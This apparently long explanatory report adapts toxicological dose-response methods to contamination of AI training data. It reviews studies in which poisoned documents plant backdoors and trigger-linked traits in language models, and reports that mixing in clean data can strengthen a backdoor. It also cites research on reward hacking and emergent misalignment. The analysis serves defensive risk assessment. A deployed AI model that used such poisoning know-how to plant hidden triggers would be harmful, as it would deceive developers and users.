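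The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on sets of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. A limit stated as a count should therefore include the training settings it is based on.

The backdoors also faded when training continued on clean data alone. The German backdoor in Pythia weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further updates, and its rate of decline depended on how the researchers had distributed the poison. In Llama, enough clean fine-tuning after the poison almost eliminated the backdoor. Timing therefore matters for models as it does for the body, but the comparison is limited because poison scattered throughout training keeps renewing the backdoor until the end.

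### Contaminants that dilution weakens

Leaked test questions behave differently. If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the pretraining data, a model can memorise them and score higher than its ability warrants. This is less harmful than a backdoor, but it is useful here because researchers have separately varied the number of copies, model size and training length.

Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training data between 4 and 144 times, then compared the models' scores on those questions with their scores on unseen questions. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the score by 5 percentage points for a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Longer training shrank the gain. In the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of training, but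 nothing detectable at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

When model and data grew together at the Chinchilla ratio, the two effects roughly offset each other. Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the largest, even though their share of the data fell roughly thirteenfold. The gain grew less at higher doses, partly because scores were already close to 100 percent. Bordt and colleagues see no clear trend overall. Dilution does work for leaked questions, but someone who looked only at models trained at that ratio could conclude that it doesn't.

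*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the pattern by a model's capacity to memorise and its incentive to do so. Capacity is the number of parameters. Incentive is how much memorising the questions would reduce the training loss, the average prediction error that training is designed to minimise. If leaked questions make up 0.1 percent of the tokens, and memorising them would cut the loss on those tokens by 3 units, the average loss would fall by 0.003. With ten times as much fresh text and the same leaked questions, it would fall by only 0.0003, so training would push less strongly towards memorising them. The paper therefore measures the dose as a proportion of tokens and adjusts the response for model size.

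Later experiments support the part about dilution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on up to 3,162 copies of a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the scores, while about 100 copies raised them to the maximum. Training on up to 16 times as much fresh data made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the leaked solutions, although it improved uncontaminated models. The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, and the researchers trained one model per condition.

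*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested models at a more realistic scale of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The same book passages, biographies and test questions were inserted into sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models memorised them less well in the larger set. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean data erased the effect of even 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated that test and still detected an effect at 144 copies, but attributed this effect to differences between the groups of questions.

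Share also predicts some harms that have little to do with memorising exact text. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one image generator on 1 million images and another on 8 million, with the same 96,000 unsafe images in each set. The first produced unsafe images for 26.2 percent of the test prompts and the second for 20.6 percent. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the first also saw each unsafe image about eight times as often. To separate share from exposure, the researchers kept the share at 0.6 percent and doubled the length of training. The rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent.

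Similar evidence exists for traits that pass through model-written text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that 2,000 affected examples in a set of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, both 40% of the data. The count probably also matters when it is small, since *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples.

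Souly and colleagues trained no model on more than twice the Chinchilla amount, and leaked questions lost their effect only well beyond that. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in their models might therefore fail in a model trained for ten times as long. Backdoors may last better than leaked questions, since every poisoned document teaches the same association and clean text rarely contains the trigger. But that is a guess, and the fading of backdoors under clean training is some evidence against it. Until someone tests much longer runs, the cautious choice is to assume that dilution does not protect against backdoors.

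### Unequal potency

Measuring dose by share or count assumes that every bad example is equally harmful. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested that assumption in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. The researchers then estimated how strongly each example pushed the model towards such answers, removed some of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each selection.

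Removing a random fifth of the examples left the misalignment rate almost unchanged. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent, so the harm increased even though the count of bad examples fell by 20 percent. The gap was wider when training used only 5 percent of the data, about 295 examples. One selection gave a rate of up to 60 percent and another gave 20 percent.

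Toxicologists face this problem with mixtures of related chemicals. They choose one as the index chemical, give each of the others a relative potency factor, multiply each amount by its factor and add up the results. In the World Health Organization's 2005 scheme for dioxins, TCDD, the most toxic, has a factor of 1 and TCDF, a related compound, has a factor of 0.1. A meal with 10 picograms of TCDD and 100 of TCDF therefore counts as 20 picograms of TCDD. The method assumes that the chemicals act in the same way and that their relative potency is the same at every dose.

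An assessor could try to assign potency factors to broad categories of training data. In Friedrich and colleagues' unfiltered data, images of weapons made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe images but accounted for 0.8 points of the rise in unsafe output. Nudity made up 27.9 percent and accounted for 1.8 points, so it was about three times as potent per image. But a potency factor holds only for the endpoint it was measured on. Wrong health advice was three times as potent as insecure code at causing misaligned answers, yet both activated the "toxic persona" feature at the same dose.

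Potency factors for individual examples look much less practical. A potency factor compares the doses that produce the same response, but Paulo and colleagues report the effects of different examples at the same dose. Their rankings of examples also carried over poorly from one model to another. For car advice, OLMo's ranking had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 with those of most other models, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. An assessor also cannot judge an example's potency by how harmful it looks, because removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate.

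For accidental contamination, an average potency may be good enough, as the random removals suggest. For possible poisoning, the assessor should use the potency of the worst kind tested.

The same experiments provide some evidence about the right unit for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues kept the total at about 6,000 examples in their mixing studies, so share and count rose together and their effects can't be separated. Paulo and colleagues instead reduced the number of examples while keeping every example bad. A random 295 produced slightly more misalignment than all 5,900, which suggests that share matters more than count once there are enough examples. A random 59 produced little, but that few examples provide only about four updates, and the learning rate normally took ten to reach its full value. When the researchers repeated the most influential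 59 to match the original length of training, most of the misalignment returned.

### Which unit for which harm

A small experiment can often settle whether to use share or count. The assessor trains three models: one on 6,000 examples, 600 of them bad; one on 60,000 examples, 600 of them bad; and one on 60,000 examples, 6,000 of them bad. Count is the right unit if the two models with 600 bad examples show equal harm, and share is the right unit if the two with 10 percent bad examples do. If neither pair matches, both quantities matter. The result may also depend on the clean data, so the experiment should draw its clean examples from the intended training mixture.

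Without such an experiment, the existing evidence supports these defaults:

| Harm | Unit for the limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors and other deliberate poisoning | Number of documents or examples | 250 documents worked in training sets that differed more than twentyfold in size |
| Memorised text, including leaked test questions | Share of tokens, with model size and tokens per parameter | Fresh data weakens the effect and larger models strengthen it |
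| Traits inherited from a teacher | Share and number of examples | Effects followed share, but demonstrations usually need many examples |
| Emergent misalignment | Share and number of examples | The mixing studies changed both together |
| Lower scores after fine-tuning on model-written data | Share of examples, with the size of the set | Existing studies varied the share but did not test it against count |

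If a batch contains several kinds of bad data with known potencies, the assessor can weight the amount of each kind by its potency before adding the amounts up. If the potencies are unknown, the limit for the most potent kind should apply to the total.

The limit should cap both share and count, and require the data to satisfy both, when the evidence does not separate the two, when the contamination could be either accidental or deliberate, or when developers will apply the limit to training sets much larger or smaller than those in the study. Suppose the limit, before any uncertainty factors, is 0.1 percent of tokens and 100 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The two caps allow the same amount in a training set of 168 million tokens. The count is stricter in larger sets, including almost any pretraining corpus. The share is stricter in smaller sets, where it prevents a developer from using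 the 100-document allowance to fill a fifth of a 500-document fine-tuning set.

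## Running the dosing study and fitting the curve

After settling on an endpoint and a unit of dose, the assessor needs a reference point. The quickest one to find is the highest dose that did no visible harm, but bad studies tend to set it too high because they miss harm that a better study would detect.

### Why the NOAEL misleads

EPA calculated in its 2012 guidance how much harm a small study can miss. If none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate could still be as high as 31 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. If none of 50 does, it could be as high as 7 percent. Across a range of study designs, the true response at doses that qualified as NOAELs averaged about 5 to 20 percent. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal has a tumour, More and colleagues put the average near 10 percent and warn that the undetected effect can be larger.

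*A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (Crump, 1984) showed how basing limits on a no-effect level penalises careful work. Suppose the livers of treated rats contain 18.4 grams of fat on average and those of untreated rats 15.1 grams. The difference is statistically significant with 100 rats in each group but not with 25, so the same dose can count as a no-effect level in the smaller study and justify a higher limit.

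In another of his examples, a company's two-year study finds that animals lose weight at all three doses, and the loss grows steadily with the dose. The regulator rules that the study did not establish a no-effect level and demands another two-year study at lower doses. The new results fall on the trend shown by the first study.

Crump proposed the benchmark dose as an alternative. He used the name for the lower confidence limit on the estimated dose, which assessors now call the BMDL. Larger studies narrow the uncertainty, so they tend to raise the BMDL.

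### Choosing the benchmark response

For yes-or-no outcomes, assessors usually define the benchmark response as extra risk. If P(*d*) is the probability of harm at dose *d*, then

BMR = [P(BMD) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)].

Extra risk is the rise in risk above the background rate, divided by the share of animals that would have stayed healthy without the dose. If 20 percent of unexposed rats develop tumours, 80 percent do not, so an extra risk of 10 percent means 8 more rats with tumours in every hundred, or 28 in total.

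For outcomes measured on a scale, such as body weight or a test score, the benchmark response is a relative change from the background. *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the fitted curve starts at 8.7. A 5 percent rise from there is 9.14, which the curve reaches at a dose of 21.5. The lower bound on that dose is 18.

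EFSA's default for yes-or-no outcomes is an extra risk of 10 percent, and US assessors have used 5 percent for harm to developing fetuses. The default is 10 percent because that is about the smallest increase most animal studies can detect. It does not mean that harming one animal in ten is acceptable.

A developer can measure smaller changes, because generating a few thousand more answers from a trained model takes little compute. If a model never gave dangerous advice before, an extra risk of 10 percent means it now does so on one test prompt in ten. For harms this severe, a benchmark response of 1 percent, or even 0.1 percent, seems more sensible.

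If the benchmark response is small, the study may have no results near it, and the estimated dose then depends on the shape of the curve where there is no data. More and colleagues therefore prefer a benchmark response within the range of responses that the study observed. They also advise against raising it afterwards to get a neater estimate.

### From a curve to a lower bound

Different curves can fit the same results and still give very different benchmark doses. EPA's *Draft Benchmark Dose Modeling Results for o-Dichlorobenzene* (2026) includes a study in which mice breathed this industrial solvent for 13 weeks. A change in the lining of the nose appeared in none of 10 mice at zero dose, 3 of 10 at about 2 parts per million (ppm), 8 of 10 at 4 ppm and 8 of 10 at 8 ppm. EPA fitted eleven curves and used an extra risk of 10 percent. Five of them show the spread:

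| Curve | BMD (ppm) | BMDL (ppm) | EPA's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probit | 0.79 | 0.018 | Questionable |
| Log-logistic | 0.79 | 0.15 | Questionable |
| Hill | 1.82 | 0.20 | Viable |
| One-term multistage | 0.43 | 0.29 | Recommended |
| Probit | 1.17 | 0.80 | Questionable |

The recommended curve has a background of practically zero, so the probability of harm at dose *d* is 1 − exp(−0.246*d*). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives *d* = 0.43 ppm. EPA chose the curve because it had the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter.

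The same data also show that a NOAEL can be a poor limit. At 2 ppm, three of ten mice had the change. The difference between three in ten and none is not statistically significant, so an assessor who relied on significance alone would call 2 ppm the NOAEL. That dose is seven times the recommended BMDL.

Picking one curve ignores the possibility that another is right. Hardy and colleagues therefore made model averaging EFSA's preferred method. Every candidate curve contributes to the estimate, and curves that fit better get more weight. EFSA's current guidance, by More and colleagues, still recommends averaging but uses Bayesian statistics. For yes-or-no outcomes, the assessor starts with eight curves, normally treats them as equally likely, and then updates their weights using the data. The result is a probability distribution for the benchmark dose. The BMDL is its 95 percent lower bound,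 so the true benchmark dose has a 5 percent chance of being lower, and the BMDU is the matching upper bound.

The ratio of BMDU to BMDL measures how precisely the data determine the benchmark dose. For EPA's recommended curve, it is about 2.3. When the ratio exceeds 50, More and colleagues advise against relying on the BMDL without further thought.

Bayesian methods meet that standard more often. *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) compared EFSA's new Bayesian method with the older one in simulations based on a study of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. The ratio was below 50 for 83 percent of the Bayesian estimates and for only 3 percent of the older method's estimates. Two of the researchers also worked on EFSA's guidance.

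Part of this gain comes from assumptions. The bisphenol data only loosely determine where the response levels off, and the Bayesian method makes up for this with a prior, a starting guess about the plausible range. Assessors can use earlier studies to narrow the broad default priors, but More and colleagues warn that a misplaced prior will bias the benchmark dose. Toxicologists can draw on decades of data from control animals, but training studies have very little comparable history, so an assessor should probably keep the default priors and accept wider intervals.

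### Training runs in the role of animals

In a dosing study of training data, each training run takes the place of an animal. Suppose the control models are fine-tuned on 6,000 trusted examples. For a dose of 5 percent, the assessor replaces 300 of those with examples from the suspect batch and keeps everything else the same, including the number of training steps. The trusted examples should match the suspect ones in topic, format and length, or the study will partly measure the effect of those differences.

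The doses need to cover the part of the curve where the response is rising. More and colleagues look for at least three distinguishable levels of response: the control level, the maximum and something in between. Two levels can be enough if some non-zero doses produce a response similar to the control's. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, for example, 100 poisoned documents had no effect and 250 worked, so the benchmark dose probably lies between the two. If every non-zero dose produces a near-maximum response, the benchmark dose could be almost anywhere below the lowest of them.

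The conditional misalignment results have that weakness because GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt was already close to its maximum at 20 percent insecure code. A follow-up study might use doses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 20 percent. In a set of 6,000 examples, the non-zero doses would range from 15 to 1,200 insecure examples.

The easiest mistake is to treat every answer as an independent data point. Toxicologists who study birth defects can make the same mistake with pups. Pups from one litter share a mother, so ten pups from one litter provide less evidence than ten pups from ten litters. Similarly, answers from one training run share a set of weights. If that run happened to turn out unusually misaligned, asking it another thousand questions would measure its misalignment more precisely but wouldn't show whether other runs at the same dose would turn out that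 way.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If a study collects *N* answers in total, with *m* from each run, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the within-run correlation, a measure of how much more alike two answers from the same run are than two from different runs. Take 3 runs of 800 answers and assume that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 799 × 0.1, or 80.9, so the 2,400 answers carry as much information as about 30 independent ones. More questions would not help, because three runs can never provide more than 30 at that correlation. Spreading the same 2,400 answers over 30 runs of 80 would provide about 270.

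If none of 2,400 answers is misaligned, the true rate is probably below 0.15 percent, provided the answers are independent. It could be as high as 12 percent if they carry only as much information as 30 independent answers.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a fairly pessimistic one. With an average misalignment rate of 20 percent, it implies a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points across runs. At a correlation of 0.003, the same 3 runs would be worth about 700 independent answers. A pilot study with several runs at one dose can estimate the correlation before the assessor runs the rest of the study.

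Each run should use a new random seed and draw its own sample from the suspect batch. Otherwise the study measures only one set of bad examples, and Paulo and colleagues found that some bad examples are much more potent than others.

For yes-or-no answers, EFSA's guidance includes a version of its curves that estimates the within-litter correlation along with the benchmark dose. A simpler method is to treat each run's rate of bad answers as a single continuous measurement. This fails when the control rate is zero, because a relative change from zero is undefined.

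### A worked case: unsafe images

*No Safe Dose*, the image-generation study by Friedrich and colleagues, is among the few training experiments with a fitted dose-response curve. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on seven sets of images, using the same random seed and 100,000 steps each time. The images came from other image generators, mainly versions of FLUX and Midjourney, so the contaminant was model output.

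A safety classifier labelled 96,000 of the 7.94 million images (1.2 percent) as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues removed them all to make the zero dose, and duplicated them to reach 5 and 9.6 percent. Each trained model then produced 10,000 images, 90 percent of them from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content, and the same classifier judged the results. The last column gives the value of their fitted curve at each dose.

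| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Unsafe outputs | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.85 million | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.94 million | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% | 21.9% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| 5% | 8.24 million | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.64 million | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% | 26.3% |

The curve is a Hill function, which pharmacologists use for effects that rise and then level off. With the dose *p* in percent, it is

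unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16).

The background is 16.6 percent, and contamination can add at most 10.6 points, so the curve levels off at about 27 percent. The effect reaches half its maximum at a dose of 1.2 percent. The exponent, 1.16, sets how steeply the curve rises.

Friedrich and colleagues do not calculate a benchmark dose, but anyone can get one by solving the equation for *p*. If *r* is the rise in percentage points, then

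*p* = 1.2 × [*r* / (10.6 − *r*)]^(1/1.16).

With a background of 16.6 percent, an extra risk of 1 percent is 0.01 × 83.4, or 0.83 percentage points. The benchmark dose for that increase is 0.14 percent contamination. It rises to 0.83 percent for an extra risk of 5 percent, and to 3.7 percent for EFSA's default of 10 percent. The dose rises more than 25-fold while the benchmark response rises tenfold, because the curve flattens. An extra risk above about 13 percent has no benchmark dose because the curve never gets that high.

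#### How far to trust the curve

Friedrich and colleagues report that the Hill curve explains 94 percent of the variation in the results (R² = 0.94), compared with 88 percent for a square-root curve, 87 percent for a logarithmic one and 70 percent for a straight line. This is weaker support for the Hill curve than it seems, because the curve has four parameters and the study's seven models cover only four doses. The curve can therefore pass almost exactly through the average result at each dose. No curve based on dose alone could explain more than 94 percent, because the remaining variation is between models that had the same dose.

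The straight line and the square-root curve have two parameters each. After the AIC penalty for the Hill curve's two extra parameters, the Hill curve scores about one point better than the square-root curve, which is too little to choose between them. The choice of curve matters at low doses. When refitted to the same seven results, the square-root curve gives a benchmark dose of about 0.08 percent for an extra risk of 1 percent, and the straight line gives 1.1 percent.

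Friedrich and colleagues also did not validate the curve in the way they describe. They trained the 1-million-image model at 9.6 percent after the other six, and present it as a validation point for which the curve predicted 26.3 percent. But they also say that they fitted the curve to all seven models, including that one. Even if an earlier fit left it out, they already had a result at the same dose from the 8.64-million-image model. The new model therefore tested whether the size of the training set matters, and showed little about the shape of the curve. They give the new model's measured value as 26.4 percent in one place, which is the older model's result, and 26.2 percent in another.

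A better test comes from a model that they later trained on 0.6 percent unsafe images, half the lowest dose in the fit. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, it produced unsafe images at a rate 2.7 points higher than a zero-dose model did. The Hill curve predicts an increase of 3.3 points, and the difference between the predicted and measured increases is within sampling error. This is decent evidence for the curve at that dose, though it comes from a single run.

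A subtler problem is that the duplicates changed the contaminant's composition. Friedrich and colleagues drew them in equal numbers from nine categories of unsafe image. In the larger 9.6 percent set, weapons and drugs fell to about 14 percent of the unsafe images, less than half their original share. Self-harm rose from 0.2 percent to about 10 percent, so roughly 200 pictures appeared about 400 times each. A toxicologist would object that the high-dose animals had received a different mixture. But the 1-million-image model at 9.6 percent used the original mixture without duplicates and came within 0.2 points of the model trained on the larger set, so the total rate does not seem to depend much on the mixture.

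The zero dose may not have been zero either. The main classifier flagged none of its images as unsafe, but a majority of three other classifiers flagged 1.0 percent, nearly as much as the lowest dose in the fit. Friedrich and colleagues argue convincingly that so few images cannot explain a background of 16.6 percent, but these images could still shift the bottom of the curve. A model trained only on images that all four classifiers classified as safe produced 13.6 percent unsafe images, so stricter filtering reduced unsafe output almost as much as lowering the dose from 1.2 percent to zero had.

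The choice of judge also affects the result. At a dose of 1.2 percent, the extra risk was 4.8 percent when measured with the main classifier and 2.0 percent with LlamaGuard, one of the other three judges.

#### How many runs it would take

Friedrich and colleagues trained four more models at zero dose and four more at 1.2 percent, each with a different seed, and generated five sets of 10,000 images from each model. The average share of unsafe images ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 percent across the five zero-dose models, but only from 21.6 to 22.0 percent across the five models at 1.2 percent.

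They calculated the confidence interval for the zero dose, 16.7 to 18.8 percent, as if the 25 scores from five models were independent, which is the litter mistake. With one average per model, the interval is 15.3 to 20.1 percent, more than twice as wide. It still does not overlap with the interval for 1.2 percent contamination, so the harm at that dose looks real.

These figures need checking. In the table of scores for each dose, the first row is identical to the first column, although the row should show one model with five generation seeds and the column should show five models with one seed. One zero-dose model also scored 13.5 percent with one generation seed and 19.9 percent with another, but sampling error on 10,000 images should be only about 0.4 points.

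If the estimated spread between zero-dose models is roughly right, their averages have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The within-run correlation is then about 0.003, far below the 0.1 assumed earlier. But even this small correlation makes a small benchmark response hard to detect. An extra risk of 1 percent is a rise of 0.83 points, less than half the standard deviation between runs. An assessor comparing two doses directly would need about 90 runs at each dose to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. Each of the original runs took roughly 120 GPU-hours, so the comparison would take about 22,000 GPU-hours.

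Fitting a curve needs fewer runs than that, because it also uses results from higher doses. But the seven main runs cannot support a trustworthy BMDL for an extra risk of 1 percent. The 0.14 percent figure is a central estimate, and an assessor should not use it as a reference point.

### Signs of a bad fit

Software will produce a benchmark dose from almost any data. More and colleagues list four warning signs that should make an assessor reconsider it:

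- None of the candidate curves fits well.
- The BMD is more than 20 times the BMDL.
- The BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL.
- The BMD is less than a tenth of the lowest non-zero dose.

They adapted their cut-offs from the EPA's and admit that no statistical theory supports the exact numbers. The log-probit curve for the solvent fails the second test because its BMD is 44 times its BMDL. The estimate of 0.14 percent for unsafe images barely passes the fourth test because it is about an eighth of the lowest dose in the fit.

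When the BMDL is unusable, More and colleagues prefer to use the most likely benchmark dose, with the NOAEL as a last resort. In either case, the assessor should report the full interval next to the chosen figure so whoever sets the limit can see how weak the evidence is.

EFSA's standard curves may also be the wrong shape for trained models. For yes-or-no outcomes, all eight eventually rise to 100 percent, because a large enough dose of most poisons will harm every animal. Aerts and colleagues exclude curves that level off lower as biologically implausible. Yet unsafe images levelled off near 27 percent, and GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt barely rose above 22 percent. An assessor can avoid this problem by treating each run's rate as a measurement on a scale, because EFSA's curves for such measurements can level off at any height. The older Dutch program PROAST also includes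 some yes-or-no curves that level off below 100 percent.

Very high doses can also produce less of the measured effect than lower ones. In a study of lasiocarpine, a plant toxin, rats on the highest dose had fewer tumours than those on lower doses, presumably because they died before tumours could develop. Similarly, a model trained on too much bad data might become incoherent, and a grader looking for coherent harmful advice would then find less of it. EFSA's guidance allows the assessor to leave out the highest dose in such cases, but only with evidence that a different effect has interfered.

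More and colleagues wrote their guidance for chemicals in food, but they think the method could reasonably work in other fields on two conditions. The assessor must define the harm as a change relative to the background, which is easy for trained models. The dose-response relationship must be monotonic, meaning that a higher dose never does less harm. Training data does not always meet the second condition, and model averaging cannot fix this, because every candidate curve is monotonic. If harm peaks at a middle dose and then falls, the averaged curve will still only rise, and the benchmark dose can end up well above the dose where harm begins.

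## Testing the data in the mixture it will be trained in

In some training data, the trusted examples have an effect of their own, so adding more of them in a dosing study may not weaken the contaminant. Toxicologists, by contrast, usually assume that whatever they dilute a poison with has no effect of its own and can only weaken the poison.

### How toxicologists treat mixtures

The default method for predicting what a mixture will do is dose addition, the assumption behind the potency factors for dioxins. It treats the chemicals in a mixture as dilutions of one another. Suppose that *p*₁ is the first chemical's share of the mixture and *D*₁ is the dose of it that would cause some chosen effect on its own. The dose of the whole mixture that causes the same effect is then

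*D*(mix) = 1 / (*p*₁/*D*₁ + *p*₂/*D*₂ + …).

If 10 mg of one chemical or 40 mg of another causes an effect, an equal mixture of the two causes it at 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/40), or 16 mg. If the second chemical is inert, its term is zero and the mixture causes the effect at 20 mg, which contains the same 10 mg of the active chemical that causes it alone.

For chemicals that harm the body in unrelated ways, toxicologists can use independent action, which treats the harms as statistically independent events. If one chemical alone would harm 10 percent of animals and another would harm 20 percent, the two together would harm 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Adding an inert ingredient leaves the total unchanged.

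Some mixtures do more harm than either formula predicts, an effect toxicologists call synergism. Melamine and cyanuric acid each have low toxicity, but *The Melamine Incident* describes much more severe kidney damage in animals that swallowed them together. The two can combine into crystals, and *Long-term follow-up of nephrotoxicity in rats administered both melamine and cyanuric acid* reports that the pair produced crystals but melamine alone did not.

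Synergism seems to be uncommon. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) cites a review that found it in 7 percent of 194 pesticide pairs and 26 percent of 136 pairs of antifouling chemicals, which keep ships' hulls clean. Departures from dose addition rarely exceeded a factor of ten, and 95 percent of the synergistic pesticide pairs included one of two kinds of chemical.

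Regulators can therefore write rules about dilution. The EU's labelling law, reproduced in REACH Online's *Bridging principles for the classification of mixtures*, often lets a company that dilutes a tested mixture rely on the original test. The diluent must be no more hazardous than the mixture's least hazardous ingredient, and it must not be expected to change the hazards of the other ingredients.

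That condition can fail even in chemistry. In *Challenging Additivity*, Eccles, Gaston and colleagues (2026) mixed six chemicals that activate a receptor in human cells with seven that showed no activity alone. In two of three mixtures, the inactive chemicals did not significantly change potency. In the third, which had roughly equal parts of every chemical, the full mixture reached half its maximum effect at about a quarter of the concentration that the six active chemicals needed. Eccles and colleagues suggest that the inactive chemicals changed how well the others dissolved, or had weak activity that the individual tests missed.

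### Homeopathic learning

Clarke and colleagues found that diluting poisoned training data can make its effect stronger. They named this homeopathic learning, after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger, for which there is no reliable evidence in medicine.

Their main experiment, which produced the German-speaking student described earlier, used number lists like those in Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, instructed to answer only in German. It wrote lists for prompts in which the user was called Michael, and the researchers kept only valid lists of integers, so the data contained no German. The same model without the instruction wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. A student fine-tuned on 5,000 of the Michael lists never answered ordinary questions in German. A student fine-tuned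 on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

A larger dataset also means more training, so Clarke and colleagues checked whether extra training alone could make a student answer in German. They trained a student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and it never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never rose above 4 percent. Repetition was not the cause either, because students that saw 50,000 poisoned and 1 million clean lists, each only once, reached 84 percent.

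The researchers also held the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero when no lists were poisoned, rose to 58.7 percent when 30 percent were, and fell to zero when all of them were. In a second, independent set of runs, the rate peaked at 46 percent when 35 percent of the lists were poisoned, so the peak's height and position are uncertain. There is little doubt that the peak exists, because teachers that answered in Spanish and French produced curves of the same shape.

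Clarke and colleagues then looked for the effect in other settings:

| Behaviour measured, with the trigger present | Model | Poisoned examples alone | With matching clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% (5,000 lists) | 72.0% (100,000 lists added) |
| Answers in the style of the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% (600 bird names) | 71.9% (20,000 names added) |
| Misaligned answers after training on reward hacking | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% (970 examples) | 15.7% (194 poisoned, 776 clean) |
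| Misaligned answers after training on a misaligned teacher's number lists | Qwen3-8B | 13.5% (300,000 lists) | 74.6% (best mixture of 300,000 lists) |
| Handwritten digits misread as a 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% (500 digits) | 60.5% (9,000 digits added) |

The bird experiment used names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The poisoned examples gave obsolete names to a user called Michael, and the clean examples gave names still in use to James or Alice. No teacher model wrote any of the examples, so the effect does not depend on subliminal learning. With Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, a grading model classified 77.3 percent of answers as 19th-century after training on 600 obsolete names, compared with 7.7 percent in a control that had 100 obsolete names and the same amount of training. These percentages are probably too high, because when someone checked 220 of the answers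 classified as 19th-century, only 55.5 percent showed a coherent persona, and a stricter rater accepted fewer.

The reward-hacking result is smaller but closer to what developers do. Reward hacking means passing a task's grading test without doing the task properly. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, and the clean ones were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Every run used 970 examples and the same number of training steps. Under the ordinary prompt, the two most misaligned mixtures scored 4.5 and 3.7 percent, about the same as the untrained model. Taking the best of five checkpoints in each run inflates the 15.7 percent figure a little, but students trained only on clean data reached just 5.4 percent by the same method.

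The image classifier gives the clearest evidence about exposure. Its poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, mislabelled as 7. The researchers tested whether the patch also made the classifier misread 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. Training always took 1,500 steps, so adding clean digits reduced the number of times the classifier saw each poisoned digit from about 38 to about 8. The misreading rate still rose sixfold. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2 percent, so the rate rose only when the clean digits were of the same kind as the poisoned ones.

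### A possible explanation

Suppose someone gets a rash every time she eats strawberries with cream. She can't tell which food is responsible, and if she eats a lot of cream she may well blame the cream. If she ate a few bowls of cream alone and got no rash, she would know the strawberries were responsible. She would learn more about strawberries from those few bowls than from another hundred bowls of both.

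In Clarke and colleagues' explanation, the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, and the student links the teacher's influence to the task because it makes up most of each example. Ordinary conversation doesn't include number lists, so the influence doesn't show there. Clean lists contain the task without the influence, so only the name can account for it.

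They express this as a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large changes from a starting point. The share of the trait that the student links to the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* ranges from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent the penalty, which works as if the student had also trained on imaginary examples without the trait: *a* with only the task and *c* with only the trigger. The constant *c* is much larger than *a* because a name is a small part of a prompt, so the student would have to change more to respond to it.

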